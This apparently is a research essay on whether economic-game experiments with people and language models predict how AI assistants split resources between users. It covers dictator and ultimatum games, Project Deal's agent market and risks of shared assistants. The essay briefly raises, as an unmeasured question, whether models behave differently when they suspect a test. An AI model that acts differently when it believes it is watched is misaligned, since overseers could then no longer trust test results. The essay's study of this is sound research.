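Here $W$ is the benefit from money, $M$ is the moral cost or benefit of the action, $v$ is the stakes, $n$ is the strength of the social norm against the action, and $s$ is the amount of scrutiny. An experimenter who records every choice raises $s$, so keeping all the money feels worse than it would in private. When the stakes are low, being generous costs little money. Volunteers may also differ from other people, and they bring habits from their own lives that the experimenter can't control.

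Their main example comes from List's work with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. List then sent undercover buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was studying them. Higher offers made little difference to quality there, except where a buyer could have the card checked and might come back. In a separate dictator game with $10, 22 of 48 people gave at least $3 under normal conditions. Only 12 of 77 did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, though Levitt and List mention later data that cast doubt on this result.

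Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, summarise the reply by the economist Colin Camerer. He argued that these differences matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that researchers can redesign an experiment to resemble the setting they care about. Kessler and Vesterlund think the two sides mostly agree that the direction of an effect should carry over, even if its size doesn't. They use a framework by Armin Falk and James Heckman in which an outcome depends on everything that affects it:

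$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_N)$$

An experiment changes one factor, $X_1$, and holds the others fixed. The size of its effect on the outcome, $Y$, carries over to assistants in use if each one-unit increase in $X_1$ changes $Y$ by the same amount, whatever the values of the other factors. For the direction to carry over, raising $X_1$ only has to move $Y$ the same way every time, whatever those values are.

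Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, found that people's choices in the games poorly explained their behaviour outside them. Their working paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), describes three visits in one week. On the first, participants reported how often they had helped others. On the second, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games, and were paid for one of them. On the third, as they left the laboratory, they met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help. Their choices in the games predicted neither the past behaviour they had reported nor how they acted in the staged situations.

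Other studies had found correlations, but it is hard to know how much weight to give them, because researchers had not agreed on what a game should predict. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals, which connected the games to 46 settings, including charity, tipping, taxes and bargaining between couples. A researcher who finds no correlation can say the game wasn't meant for that setting, and one who tries enough settings will eventually find a correlation by chance. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, conclude that strong claims require more field experiments that connect the laboratory with the settings of interest.

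### The same model in a different product

Language models make some of this easier. A researcher can give one model both a laboratory game and a real dispute, thousands of times, without the first affecting the second, and volunteering isn't an issue. But an assistant in use has a long system prompt, tools and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations, any of which could change or reverse an effect.

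Klem and Peters compared developer interfaces with consumer websites and found that even the ranking of models can change between them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides of a conflict far more often than ChatGPT-5.3 on the developer interface, but slightly less often on the websites.

On Muses-Bench, GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 at choosing between conflicting requests, so a company can't assume that a newer version of a model will do as well as the older one. The safest course is to rerun the test after every update on the product itself, with its real system prompt and tools.

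### Whether models recognise the game

People under scrutiny know that an experimenter is watching, whereas a language model may recognise the experiment from its training data and repeat the published result. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models for this by changing the payoffs of familiar games.

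In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing, so accepting is worthwhile only if the offer is above 40. An offer of 30 is especially informative because a responder who follows the new payoffs should reject it, while one who copies typical human behaviour would usually accept it. Bin Tareaf gave the models a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, because a model that received only its own offers might never receive one that distinguishes between these two behaviours.

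Only the one model with special training in reasoning placed its cutoff where the new payoffs required. Two moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Three never had a clear cutoff. Another developed one only after the payoffs changed, and put it at the usual human value instead of the profitable one. That model's choice is the best evidence of a memorised answer. The models with no clear cutoff may not have understood the game, so failing to follow the payoffs isn't proof of memorisation.

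In the same study, showing the same information in a different form, such as a table, changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content, such as a moral framing or a selfish persona, did so in 56 of 111. This suggests that results are fairly robust to small changes in presentation. But real assistants differ from laboratory prompts mostly in content, where results are least likely to carry over. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the larger models behind commercial assistants may behave differently.

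A model that recognises a game may also still reason about it without relying on memory, just as an economist who knows the ultimatum game can work out the best reply to new payoffs. Nor does recognition show that a model behaves better because it suspects a test. To measure that, researchers would need to present the same dispute both as an obvious experiment and as ordinary work. Cook and colleagues' disguised dictator game came close, but the disguise also removed the recipient.

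### Predicting a choice from earlier choices

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested how well a model's behaviour under some wordings predicts its behaviour under another in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They ran five models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1) on seven games and decision problems, including the dictator and ultimatum games.

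For each game, the researchers wrote many versions with the same payoffs but different stories and styles. They fitted a simple rule to some of the versions, predicting the model's choice from the payoffs alone, and applied it to a version they had left out. They then fitted a second rule to the left-out version. If story and style don't matter, the two rules should predict the model's choices in that version equally well.

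To compare them, the researchers looked at how often each combination of predicted choice $\hat{a}$ and actual choice $a$ occurred under each rule. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of frequencies, the *total variation distance* between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\hat{a},\, a} \left| P(\hat{a}, a) - Q(\hat{a}, a) \right|$$

If a score between 0 and 1 is based on predicted and actual choices, a distance of 0.1 means that its average can differ by at most 0.1 between the rules. This limit holds for every such score, so the researchers don't have to pick one.

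The transferred rules often predicted worse than the rules fitted directly. Asking models to reason step by step improved transfer on average, though not in every case. DeepSeek-R1 did better than the other models. The poor transfer casts doubt on any study that estimates a model's "generosity" from one prompt and treats it as a lasting trait.

Dong and colleagues argue that a model can't be aligned with a user's wishes if its choices depend on details that don't affect payoffs. They assume that the user has exactly one best answer for each set of payoffs, which is a strong assumption when the subject is fairness. For example, they treat the labels "Employee 47" and "Player A" as interchangeable, but somebody might reasonably think that an employer owes more to an employee than to a stranger.

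### Calling something fair and acting on it

A model's opinion about what is fair may also be a poor guide to its decisions, as it was in Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce's medical cases. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) includes a money game that tests the same link between judgment and action. People and models had 30 cents and could give any amount to "Person X". In one version, Person X had made a "Bayesian" judgment, which relies on statistics about groups, and in the other an "egalitarian" one, which treats the groups alike. The median person gave nothing to the Bayesian Person X and 15 cents to the egalitarian one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave those same amounts in every run. GPT-4o's median gift was 15 cents in both versions, and its gifts differed only slightly between them.

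Person X's views therefore determined whether Claude shared anything but hardly affected GPT-4o. An office assistant built on that Claude model might treat Ben worse when allocating the meeting room because of an unrelated opinion he had expressed in the group chat. Both models are old, though, and nobody received the money. A stricter test would compare a model's answers about what is fair with the bookings it makes when it controls a real calendar. Researchers don't seem to have published one.

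### What people expect of a model that acts for them

Even an accurate prediction wouldn't show whether people find the behaviour acceptable. Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou's January 2026 paper, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measures acceptability for the dictator and ultimatum games.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated all 11 ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds. Half rated splits chosen by a person, and the other half rated splits that a person had left to a language model. The four-point scale ran from very inappropriate to very appropriate, and the researchers converted the ratings to numbers between −1 and 1. Participants could earn an extra 50 pence by matching the most common answer in their group, so the ratings reflect what people think others consider appropriate.

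In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it is to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. Either the proposer and responder were both people, or a model replaced one of them. The table shows how the ratings changed when a model replaced the proposer.

| Amount offered, out of 10 | Making this split (dictator game) | Rejecting this offer (ultimatum game) |
|---|---|---|
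| 2 | −0.17 | no clear difference |
| 4 | −0.21 | no clear difference |
| 5 | −0.20 | no clear difference |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 8 | no clear difference | +0.15 |
| 10 | no clear difference | +0.17 |

People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model made it. But they rated even that split lower when it came from a model, which suggests that part of the effect comes from a dislike of delegating such decisions at all. The differences are also modest, since neighbouring points on the scale are 0.67 apart and a change of 0.2 is less than a third of one step.

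More surprisingly, people found it more acceptable to reject an offer above half when it came from a model than when it came from a person. The researchers suggest that a model shouldn't be too generous with the money of the person it represents. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, which offered more than 60% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's games, would often break this norm. When a model rejected offers, the ratings didn't differ significantly from those for a human responder.

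The participants judged one-off games in which a model represents one person. Their answers don't show how Ana and Ben would feel about an assistant that works for both of them, or whether they would change their minds after living with its decisions for a month.

### A market run by agents

The most detailed company trial with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then negotiated on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. In the market with binding results, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

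The company also ran three other versions of the market, and participants didn't learn which one was real until after a survey. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. This random assignment makes the comparison between the models much stronger evidence than the stories from the trial.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For items that sold more than once across versions of the experiment, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

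In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. As a hypothetical example, if the seller would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80, the sale would create $50 of benefit at either price. At $38, the seller would get $8 and the buyer $42, while at $65 the seller would get $35 and the buyer $15. The difference in prices shows that the choice of model can change how two people share the gains from a trade, but we can't tell which deal was fairer without knowing their real limits.

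Participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. But an average near the middle could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, so the spread of the ratings would be more informative. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would be common if everyone had chosen by coin toss.

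Other events from the trial are anecdotes that show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another had permission to buy itself a gift and chose 19 ping-pong balls. The participants were also colleagues at an AI company trading with money their employer had given them, and Anthropic notes that the market wasn't especially competitive. Each agent represented one person, so the trial provides little evidence about how an assistant would choose between two of its own users.

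### Other people in one person's assistant

Many assistants affect people they weren't set up to serve. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this, published up to September 2026, and identifies five ways other people become involved.

| How others become involved | Example |
|---|---|
| Several people use one assistant | A household shares an assistant that controls the heating |
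| One person's assistant deals with others | An agent negotiates a purchase or asks colleagues for information |
| Separate users rely on the same background system | Two people's sessions share a temporary data store |
| The user's files contain information about others | An assistant reads a friend's messages in the user's inbox |
| Microphones or cameras pick up people nearby | A note-taking assistant records a meeting |

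The review covers 118 risks, some of which bear directly on dividing resources between people. Group travel planners left out some people's preferences, broke the group's constraints and produced uneven results. Agents that gathered information from several people sometimes stopped before they had asked everyone who mattered. In negotiations, the other side could pressure an agent into revealing its user's limits or making concessions.

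Sharing an assistant can also affect what people tell it. In studies of shared accounts, people left out sensitive details or deleted their history because others could read it. If Ben needs the room for a private call about his health, he may not say so in a chat that Ana can see. The assistant would then compare her full explanation with his incomplete one, and even an impartial model could give her the room only because Ben left out his reason.

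For 94 of the 118 risks, the original study collected its own evidence, while the other 24 rest on argument or examples. That evidence includes laboratory benchmarks and interviews, so researchers didn't necessarily observe harm in everyday use. Chen and colleagues also excluded studies without an identifiable risk, so their numbers don't measure how often shared assistants cause problems.

Researchers had built or tested responses to 32 of the 118 listed risks and had only proposed responses to another 70. The remaining 16 had no recorded response. Chen and colleagues found no proven method for turning several people's preferences into a final plan that is both workable and fair.

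### What developers' rules say

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes how its model Claude should behave. It allows a business that deploys Claude to give different users authority over different matters, so one user might control a project's design and another its resources. Under the constitution, when Claude negotiates for somebody, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but needn't represent that party's interests.

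OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's and then the user's. By default, text that a user quotes has no authority. If an app passes Ben's request along as a quotation inside Ana's message, the assistant could therefore treat it as information rather than an instruction. If Ana and Ben both write to the assistant directly, both are users, and the ranking gives neither priority.

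These rules determine who may give instructions, but not whether need, order of asking or total benefit should decide between two people with equal authority. Muses-Bench comes close to testing rules about who may give instructions, since the model is told who has priority. There seems to be no published test of how well models follow either document when two users with equal authority want the same thing.

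### A field test for shared assistants

A field test could start with teams that already share an assistant for booking rooms or computing time. Everyone would have to agree to take part, and a person would need to be able to overrule any decision. The researchers would record each contested request, the reasons people gave and who got the resource. Colleagues from another team could rate the strength of the claims without seeing names, and the researchers could compare those ratings with the assistant's choices.

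The software would list the later request first in a randomly chosen half of the disputes before the model saw them. If the person listed first won more often, the order would be the cause. The software could also hide the names in a separately chosen random half. Comparing those decisions with the rest would show whether people's identities affect real decisions, as they do in some laboratory tests.

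Small effects need many disputes. Suppose the first-listed person wins 55% of evenly matched disputes instead of 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} = 784$$

disputes, and more if disputes within a team resemble one another. A single pair of colleagues would reveal only a large bias. If Ana and Ben had 40 evenly matched disputes and a coin decided each one, Ana would win between 14 and 26 of them about 95% of the time.

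The researchers could check whether laboratory tests predict these decisions by rewriting each dispute as a short test question, giving it to the same version of the model, and counting how often the answer matches the assistant's real decision. They should also run the real prompt twice, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the model repeats its decision 90% of the time, a laboratory test that matches 88% of decisions is nearly as good as it could be. A match of 60% would mean something in the product changes the outcome, and the researchers could add the system prompt, the chat history and the tools one at a time to find the cause.

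The test should run for several months, because people will adapt. If Ben learns that the word "urgent" gets him the room, he will use it more often, and Ana may do the same or stop asking. The researchers could track how often people claim urgency, repeat a request, overrule the assistant or stop using it. They should also ask people how fair the decisions have been, both before and after showing them how often each colleague lost, because the people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.
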